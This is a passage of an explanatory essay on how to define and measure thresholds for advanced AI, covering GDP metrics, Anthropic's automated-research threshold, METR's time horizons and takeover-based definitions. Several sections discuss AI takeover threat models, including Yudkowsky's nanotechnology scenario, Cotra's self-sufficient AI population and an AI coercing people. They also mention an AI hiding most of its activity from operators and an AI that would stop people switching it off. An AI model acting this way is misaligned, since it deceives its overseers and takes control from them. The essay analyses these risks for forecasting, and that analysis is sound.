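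One commenter on the EA Forum, where Kokotajlo had cross-posted *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, also disputed the historical example, arguing that European growth was already unusual before 1700. By the commenter's figures, Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even the first rate doubles a population in 500 years, which the commenter considered very fast for the time. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker support than it had seemed, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world output.

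Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported Kokotajlo by quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who describe how steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation. Such a technology may even lower output at first. Christiano's reply succeeds only if AI is different. It may well be different for software, since a company can switch to a better model in an afternoon, but that is harder to believe for power stations and hospitals.

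Kokotajlo says that economic growth might come before the point of no return. The argument requires only that the gap between the two be large and hard to predict. Christiano gives a good reason to expect some growth before the point of no return, but that doesn't make growth of 19 percent a year a reliable warning.

### Ability without deployment

Kokotajlo was less critical of a definition by Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who forecasts AI. Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times as high, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". If growth were 3 percent a year, it would have to rise to 30 percent. The assumption of profitable use removes much of the delay caused by slow adoption. If hospitals refuse to use an AI for ten years, their refusal doesn't change the date at which it counts as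 transformative. An AI that costs $10,000 an hour might still not qualify, because few employers would profit from using it.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* applies the same idea to individual tasks. It measures takeoff as the time between AI that "could readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the full report, defines AGI as AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The framework weights tasks by their economic value in 2022, so a task keeps its weight even after AI has made it almost worthless. This avoids the problem with the charter's definition.

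Definitions based on what AI could do for the economy lose much of the advantage of using observed effects. Statisticians can record how much the economy grew, but not how much it would have grown if every profitable use of AI had gone ahead. To estimate that, researchers have to go back to testing what the AI can do.

### Automating research

The gap between ability and deployment is probably smallest inside the companies that build AI. They can use a new model for their own research as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. Research also matters more than most work because better methods raise the output of everything else.

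Karnofsky's version is PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It means one or more AI systems that could automate essentially "all of the human activities" needed to speed up scientific and technological progress. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* treats the word "all" as the main worry, because AI might automate only 99 percent of what research needs.

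The effect of automating all but the last 1 percent of research depends on whether the percentage measures time or tasks. If people still have to do the work that takes up 1 percent of research time, and everything else becomes instant, research runs up to 100 times as fast. But if the remaining 1 percent of tasks, such as waiting for the results of a medical trial, take up half the time, automating the rest only doubles the speed.

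*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, divides the automation of AI research into stages. The first is the superhuman coder, which matches a leading company's best engineer but works much faster and more cheaply. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which meets a similar standard for all the thinking in AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. The superintelligent AI researcher, which follows, is far better than the best human researcher. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later replaced the first stage with an "automated coder" that could take over all of an AI project's coding, and they have also revised their predicted dates. The order of the stages is itself a forecast, since it assumes that AI will master coding before research judgement.

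Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has had trouble wording the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. In the February 2026 version, AI would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

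The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
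- It must be plausible that the doubling is largely due to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

A company could reach dramatic acceleration, which is an effect of AI, without AI that has the ability to substitute for its staff. This would happen if AI made its researchers much faster but the company still needed them.

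### What counts as twice the progress

Anthropic explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing power three times as useful. Together these give a ninefold increase, and two normal years give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A company that fits two years of progress into one therefore achieves an 81-fold increase that year, not the 18-fold increase that "double" might suggest.

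Doubling researchers' output would probably not double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and the easiest discoveries tend to come first. If the pace rose with the square root of researchers' output, for example, researchers would have to produce four times as much to double the pace.

Large productivity figures can therefore mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out what this implies for the speed of research, though others at METR disagree with his result. One commenter considered a case in which coding had taken half of researchers' time and extra code could not make up for a lack of other work. Even instant coding would then only double useful output. An eightfold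 rise in code would mean either that much of the new code added little or that researchers had used coding to replace some of their other work.

Surveying the researchers doesn't settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

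METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised the staff.

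Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on METR's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later rise look steeper than it was.

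A more fundamental problem with such an index is that no experiment can establish that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. Unless it does, gaining twice as many points a year does not mean that progress is twice as fast. Researchers can check whether scores rise steadily with another quantity, such as computing power, but they then have to decide that this quantity is the right measure of progress.

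Anthropic's threshold also requires judging how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed about 80 percent. Applied to the 1.9 figure, that would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of double. The threshold could still have been crossed, because Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Outsiders can do little to check METR's guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

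The uncertainty was so large that small differences in judgement decided whether the threshold was considered crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

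Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the same findings put AI research several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. World output was nowhere near doubling in four years. Kokotajlo would have predicted that AI research would accelerate before economic growth did, but this order doesn't establish where the point of no return falls.

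According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Because the threshold's wording is "observe or expect", Anthropic could cross it before any of its models did.

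## Thresholds set by the power to displace or overpower humanity

People who fear that AI will take control from humanity care about exam scores and the pace of research mainly as signs of how close that danger is. A more direct approach is to define advanced AI as AI with the abilities it would need to take over. This definition leaves out abilities that don't affect the danger. For example, being unable to tell which of two musical notes is higher lowers an AI's score on the educated-adult test, but it might not stop the AI from winning a war.

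The threshold has to be an ability that takeover requires, rather than the takeover itself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, objects to using transformative AI as the threshold for this reason. AI that disempowered all humans would certainly transform society, but that transformation is the outcome Carlsmith wants to forecast ("it's the result, not the cause").

### Systems that could seek power

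Carlsmith's own threshold is the least demanding of those tied to takeover. An "APS system" has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
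- Strategic awareness: the model it plans with represents, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith's list includes advanced capability because it makes an AI that seeks power a serious threat. It includes planning and awareness because he expects AI to seek power as a means to its other goals, and only a system that plans and understands how power is useful would do that.

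As a rough test of strategic awareness, the AI should be able to judge, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and should use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but it fails this test because it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count as planning unless it chose its words to advance some objective. These examples date from 2021. By 2026, as Cotra describes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, coding agents could run for long periods, start other agents and give them instructions, so the planning criterion excludes much less than it did then.

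Carlsmith deliberately set the standard below AGI and superintelligence, and accepts that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Carlsmith wanted a threshold that AI must reach before it becomes dangerous, even if reaching it isn't enough to make AI dangerous. Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, partly because the tasks that bring power change with society and technology. Skill at writing propaganda, for instance, might bring little power once every political party had it.

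### Enough power to dominate the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher standard in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other advantages are enough to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference pages, points out that whether an AI has this advantage depends on its situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

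Strictly speaking, a decisive strategic advantage isn't a capability threshold. If a rival stole a copy of the leading AI, the leader might lose its advantage even though its own AI hadn't changed. How much advantage a one-month lead gives also depends on how fast AI is improving. A developer therefore couldn't tell whether it had a decisive strategic advantage by testing only its own AI.

Such an advantage is hard to recognise even in hindsight. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some people think it could have used them to dominate the world, but it had only a few at first, and the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army.

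The standard also excludes some catastrophes, such as an attack in which an AI destroys both civilisation and itself without ever achieving dominance. Some writers on AI risk therefore prefer the threshold of a "major strategic advantage", meaning enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe is something like 10 million deaths or more.

### Nanotechnology as a marker

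Yudkowsky's usual standard is an AI that could kill everyone if it had no reason not to. Nobody can safely test for that, so he illustrates it with molecular nanotechnology, which also appeared in his 2008 definition of FOOM. In his scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins. It then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. That factory builds stronger machines, which copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once.

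Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, arguing that a superintelligence would think of something at least as good. A commenter on *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, a critique by the pseudonymous writer bhauth, explains why nanotechnology in particular matters to the argument. An AI that means to betray people has to wait until it can do without them, and currently only a global economy full of people can make its chips. Nanotechnology might let it build its own infrastructure sooner than anyone expects. Another commenter replied that this claim is the one that needs evidence, because it assumes the AI can skip both the giant supply chains and the slow, expensive experiments.

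Yudkowsky had suggested that enzymes able to make diamond might be physically possible, and that evolution hadn't found them. bhauth objects that adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediate molecules, which enzymes can't stabilise. A commenter who had proposed a way round this conceded that it would be very hard. The objection is serious for diamond, but an AI could use other materials. Another commenter remarked that machines could get a forest's energy by eating the trees from the ground, and wouldn't need to be stronger than wood.

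A more basic dispute was whether chemists could build structures by mechanosynthesis, which means holding molecules in chosen positions and pressing them together. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1992 book. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the tools would have "fat fingers", because a reaction involves too many atoms to control at once, and "sticky fingers", because a tool that could hold a reactive fragment couldn't let go of it. For years, experimental results supported the sceptics. Physicists at Nottingham who began work on diamond in 2008 got only a few poor images of its surface in ten months and switched to silicon.

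*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple version works. The tools are tall molecules standing on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at the top under a protective iodine atom. The researchers prepare two reactive sites on a second silicon surface, strip the iodine from one tool and line it up with the sites. They bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon stays on the second surface. The transfer succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. The researchers also made an X out of nine carbon pairs, and lengthened some pairs into chains of four atoms.

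Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter for cryonicists, who hope nanotechnology will repair frozen bodies, concludes that "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" are design problems rather than fundamental barriers. That conclusion is fair for the few reactions tested so far. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes related work by the same company, in which a redesigned tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, and says that nanotechnologies once considered infeasible are now "closer to fruition".

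Factories that could copy themselves are still a long way off. The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, with one transfer at a time and a fresh tool for each. At a success rate of 93 percent per step, a 100-step structure would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts without corrections along the way. The researchers can inspect each step and have repaired at least one error, but a self-copying factory would need vastly more than 100 steps.

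Even the demonstrations took a long time. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the website of one of the company's principal scientists, the scientist joined the company's predecessor in 2008, a banknote printer bought that firm in 2017, and the demonstrations were complete in 2026. Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI to do the much larger amount of remaining work quickly. Sceptics reply that nobody can solve the equations of quantum chemistry exactly for systems of useful size, so an AI would have to check its approximations in a laboratory, where it would have to wait for deliveries and sample preparation. People who take the scenario more seriously imagine that a million superintelligences directing a whole country's laboratories could do far more research in a year than people have done so far. Both sides admit that their probabilities are guesses.

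The carbon experiments offer a little evidence on this point. When the surfaces separate, the carbon can break away from either the tool or the silicon. In a calculation using small stand-in molecules, the bond to the tool was slightly stronger than the bond to the silicon (5.20 electronvolts against 5.14), which suggests that the carbon should leave with the tool. In practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon. A more detailed simulation did reproduce the transfer, but a designer who trusted the simpler calculation might have rejected a tool that works.

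Self-copying nanotechnology is a poor threshold for dangerous AI, even if it's a fair illustration of what a superintelligence might do, because its absence is never reassuring. If it is impossible, it will never appear, even if AI gains power by other means. If it is possible but needs many years of experiments, AI could gain power by other means first. It would coincide with the danger only if an AI could develop it quickly, and then there might be no time to act. A better threshold would be the AI's independence from people, which nanotechnology is supposed to provide, regardless of how the AI achieves it.

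### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra proposed one such threshold, a self-sufficient AI population, in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Coinlive reports that Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already defined AGI in a similar way, as AI that could continue civilisation in robot bodies after all humans disappeared. He thought this would be very difficult to measure but captured the difference between a tool and a self-sufficient form of life.

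To avoid powering down, the AIs would first need robots that can repair, and eventually replace, the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could make some extra copies of themselves by running their software more efficiently. After that they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants for them. Because the definition includes the word "indefinitely", the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. All this would take new science. Cotra expects that the population would also become more intelligent, through an intelligence explosion, but did not require this, in order to keep the threshold as low as possible.

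AIs count as self-sufficient only if the robots they need already exist. Suppose AI could run every power plant, but people still do the work. If those people died, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed, so they wouldn't qualify. Cotra set slow deployment aside in her earlier definition of transformative AI, but she considers this definition's dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate their work within about two years of AI being able to do it, and thinks that anyone who expects a much longer delay really disagrees with her about the future.

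The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a longer delay. In his debate with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he recalled visiting a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well and writing that they seemed about to be everywhere, but six years later they weren't. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to the hundred million or more cheap, durable robots that would be needed. He sees unwritten knowledge as another obstacle. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

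If Lee is right, AI could have nearly all the intelligence it needs for a decade or more before it crosses Cotra's threshold, and in those years the threshold would mostly measure robot production. Cotra considered a threshold without this problem, which AI systems would cross when they could take over the world by working together. She rejected it because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. For example, it isn't obvious whether a president who always follows an AI's advice is still in charge. Whether the electricity would stay on without people is a clearer question. Her threshold also gives people something to look for, since an AI trying to take over would probably try to depend on them less.

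The question won't always have a clear answer. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research and robots do most of the physical work, while a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether the system could manage without them. Her later post in Planned Obsolescence divides the path to independence into three milestones, which can apply to any part of the economy:

- Adequacy: if all the people left, the machines could still produce something, however slowly.
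- Parity: losing the people would do less damage than losing the machines.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Tractors have increased harvests enormously, but without people they would stand idle in the fields.

### Control without independence

Cotra makes a strong argument that an AI that wants to survive must be self-sufficient before killing everyone. If it still needed human engineers, it would soon stop running without them. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about surviving, or to one that wrongly believes it can manage alone.

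An AI need not be self-sufficient to take control, because human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Cotra accepts that AI might take over the world and firmly control it while still needing people for important physical work, and says that safety measures shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. A commenter on bhauth's critique suggests that an AI might also get its way through threats or by working with a dictator.

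Self-sufficiency is not enough for a takeover either. In Cotra's test, every human is gone, but an AI that tried to seize power would face billions of people and their armies. An AI population that could barely keep its power plants running in peacetime might not survive a few air strikes. Cotra thinks takeover would be trivial once AI reached supremacy in its own production, from chips to power, because every country would by then rely on a fully automated military. She describes that point as "well past" bare self-sufficiency.

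The number of people that AI still needs may therefore be more informative than whether it needs any. In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps coerce or recruit them all. Lee doubts that it would fall so far, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, even if robots do 99 percent of the work there. But if AI needs 30 million people now and automation replaces 99 percent of them, 300,000 will remain, and dictators have controlled far larger populations. Cotra wants someone to replace the guesses with a count by mapping the whole supply chain, recording which tasks people do and which machines do, and repeating the exercise as the number shrinks.

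## The view that capability is a continuum with no single threshold

It is hard to tell exactly when any of the thresholds described so far has been crossed. In the summer of 2026 nobody could settle whether AI research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and Cotra expects a period in which nobody will know whether AI still needs people. One response is to define the thresholds more carefully, and another is to stop using them and measure how far AI has come.

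In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach of advanced AI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The comparison suits the argument because the region has no agreed border. Passengers coming north from Los Angeles can argue about whether the town of Gilroy counts, but how much fuel they need and when they will reach the city depend on the number of miles left, not on the answer. That number was just as useful a hundred miles earlier, when nobody thought they had arrived.

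OpenAI's executives disagreed in much the same way a few months later. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said AGI was now more of a spiritual concept. About a week earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said OpenAI wasn't quite there, and around the same time its research chief, Mark Chen, said it was 80 percent of the way to AGI. The Microsoft contract no longer included the AGI clause, so little depended on which of them was right.

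The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI isn't a milestone, because nothing in particular follows from reaching it. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and showed at once what the weapon could do. An AI's economic effects depend on how people adopt it, which takes years, so no test at release can show whether it will transform the economy. They also distinguished capability from power, since a very capable system can do little if people give it little access.

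The economic part of this argument is strong where adoption is slow, but weak inside AI companies, where adoption is fastest. The part about power assumes that people will keep deciding what AI has access to, and those who fear an AI takeover doubt that assumption.

A simpler argument for measuring degree is that a yes-or-no answer discards most of what a tester has learned. It separates systems that are almost the same but fall just either side of a threshold, and groups together systems that may be very different. Decision-makers still need a threshold eventually, since a company either releases a model or doesn't. But if capability is first measured on a scale, people with different concerns can each set their own threshold.

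### Experts with a time limit

Chen's 80 percent lacks the unit a scale needs, but Ngo's t-AGI framework uses time. An AI is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage or video, a one-hour AGI to diagnose patients and write short articles, and a one-month AGI to supervise large projects and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because even projects that take much longer than a year usually break down into parts that don't.

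The framework extends to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could outdo all eight billion people working together for a year. This puts superintelligence on the same scale as a system that can recognise a cat, but much further along it.

Ngo chose time because staying coherent over a long task is hard for people and has been even harder for language models. Long tasks also take longer to train on, so developers collect less data from them. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, nearly one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

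The framework still has a threshold at every value of *t*, and each one requires deciding what counts as "most" tasks. An AI could match experts who are given a month to work on mathematics, yet do worse than experts who are given an hour to work on something else.

### Measuring a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a narrower measure that is easier to test. The current method, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to finish the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance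 of success at each task length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. An AI with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. METR's professionals also start with no background on the project, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew it might need much less time.

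Because the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, it has a simple form:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*H*/*t*)^*b*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. If both figures come from one curve, they determine it. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 70 minutes is 10.3 times shorter than 12 hours, so *b* = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.595. A 95 percent chance means odds of 19 to 1, so the 95 percent horizon is 720 / 19^(1/0.595), or about five minutes.

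| Success rate required | Astra's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 60% | 6 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

On the curve, Astra has a 56 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task, so it meets an eight-hour threshold set at 50 percent success but not one set at 60 percent. To meet one set at 80 percent, its time horizon would have to double another 2.8 times. That would take eleven months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about a year and a half if it doubles every seven, the average rate METR found for 2019 to early 2025. Astra would still succeed about one time in three on a task that takes a person a 40-hour week.

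The success rate an AI needs depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone would notice it. One correct proof in ten attempts is excellent if a computer can check them all, but someone using an AI to steer a ship would want a success rate far above 95 percent.

The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible because of design flaws, no AI could score 99 percent. The figure for a 40-hour task is also only a rough guide, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

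A model with a 50 percent success rate overall can also be consistent on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on it for those. METR has found similar trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons, which would mean that a stricter standard mostly delays when a model crosses a threshold. In early 2026, though, some people studying its data thought that the two horizons had begun to diverge.

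Measurements of capability depend as much on what counts as success as on how often models succeed. METR scores most tasks automatically, but a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. In November METR updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Kapoor welcomed the broader range of tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on the open-ended ones.

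METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An AI with a 12-hour horizon at programming and a one-minute horizon at another kind of work has no single position on the scale. This weakens the Bay Area comparison, because a car has a single position at any given time.

### Miles of unequal length

The points on METR's index of benchmark results are not equal steps, as miles are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps. Suppose an AI's chance of beating you in a mathematics test rises from 50 percent to 73 percent and then to 88 percent. The two increases are equal on a logistic scale, but nothing shows that the AI's mathematical ability rose equally each time. Likewise, nothing shows that an increase in time horizon from one minute to two reflects the same gain in ability as an increase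 from one hour to two.

Whether AI seems to improve smoothly depends partly on the scale used to plot its progress, which weakens the arguments both for and against smooth improvement. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steep upward curve on an ordinary one, and neither chart is more correct. A break in a long-standing trend would be surprising on either chart, and some questions, such as whether people can still switch the AI off, have a yes-or-no answer that doesn't depend on the chart. It is therefore more useful to debate whether a gradual rise in ability would have gradual effects.

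### Who fills the gaps

In a written debate in 2021, Ngo argued against Yudkowsky that the impact of AI should have few sharp thresholds because people will do whatever AI can't. If an AI can do most of a project, a person does the rest, and each improvement in the AI leaves the person with slightly less to do. Ngo thought early humans had gone through a sharp change because they had no such partner, and that their development would have been more gradual if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

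Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He expected companies to build industries that were mostly human, with AI doing one part, and to be satisfied with the profits, so he expected little effect on GDP until AI was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. On this view, people smooth the effects of AI only as long as AI has to work through them. The last gap is different from the others because once AI can fill it, AI no longer has to work with people.

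Yudkowsky had made a related argument in comments on Christiano's case for a slow takeoff, published with their discussion. He argued that a continuous process can still have abrupt results. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators would have a reason to wait, because they might catch it, while one that was certain of hiding everything could act. The two systems might be hours apart in development, yet the first would look harmless. Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10 percent of humanity's impact.

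Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. This is a good reason to expect steady progress at programming or customer service, but a much weaker reason to expect it in abilities that no developer is aiming for, such as hiding from the developer.

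Ngo also told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to become better at science than the least able people before it reached AGI. Since those people already have general intelligence, he thought it would be strange for AI's progress in research to stop in the narrow range between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would get stuck below that range. By late 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Either AI can do far more without general intelligence than Yudkowsky thought, or current systems have a good deal of it. Deciding between these explanations would require a threshold for general intelligence, which the continuum view tries to avoid.

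### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, expects a sudden change for another reason. He thinks the danger will come from a type of AI that nobody has built yet. In his view, most of human intelligence comes from one fairly simple learning method used throughout the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The brain's instructions must fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets.

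Byrnes argues that if researchers discovered the method, AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little in between. He guesses that human-level AI of this type would need about as much computing power as one gaming computer. It would also learn a new job much as a person does, so companies wouldn't have to spend months collecting data and building practice environments for each occupation. That would remove one of the delays that forecasts of gradual progress depend on.

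Critics reply that if such a profitable method existed, somebody would probably have found it already, or at least a weaker version. Byrnes cites wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions as things that could have come years earlier. But thousands of highly paid engineers were never looking for wheeled suitcases, as they are for better AI methods. Other critics note that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that scale matters more than the choice of design. One commenter hoped that a brain-like AI would learn badly before it learned well, which would give some warning.

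Existing trends can't settle the matter, because they all describe the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to be replaced. The trends would still be informative if language models discovered the new method, because they would first have to become very good at research, and people could watch that happen.

### The jump in pretraining loss

For most of the history of language models, the best candidate for a continuous measure of capability has been pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that AI companies should use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

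overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the numbers. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right continuation rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

The improvement has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published data, which cover models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take about three years at the old rate and five months at the new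 one.

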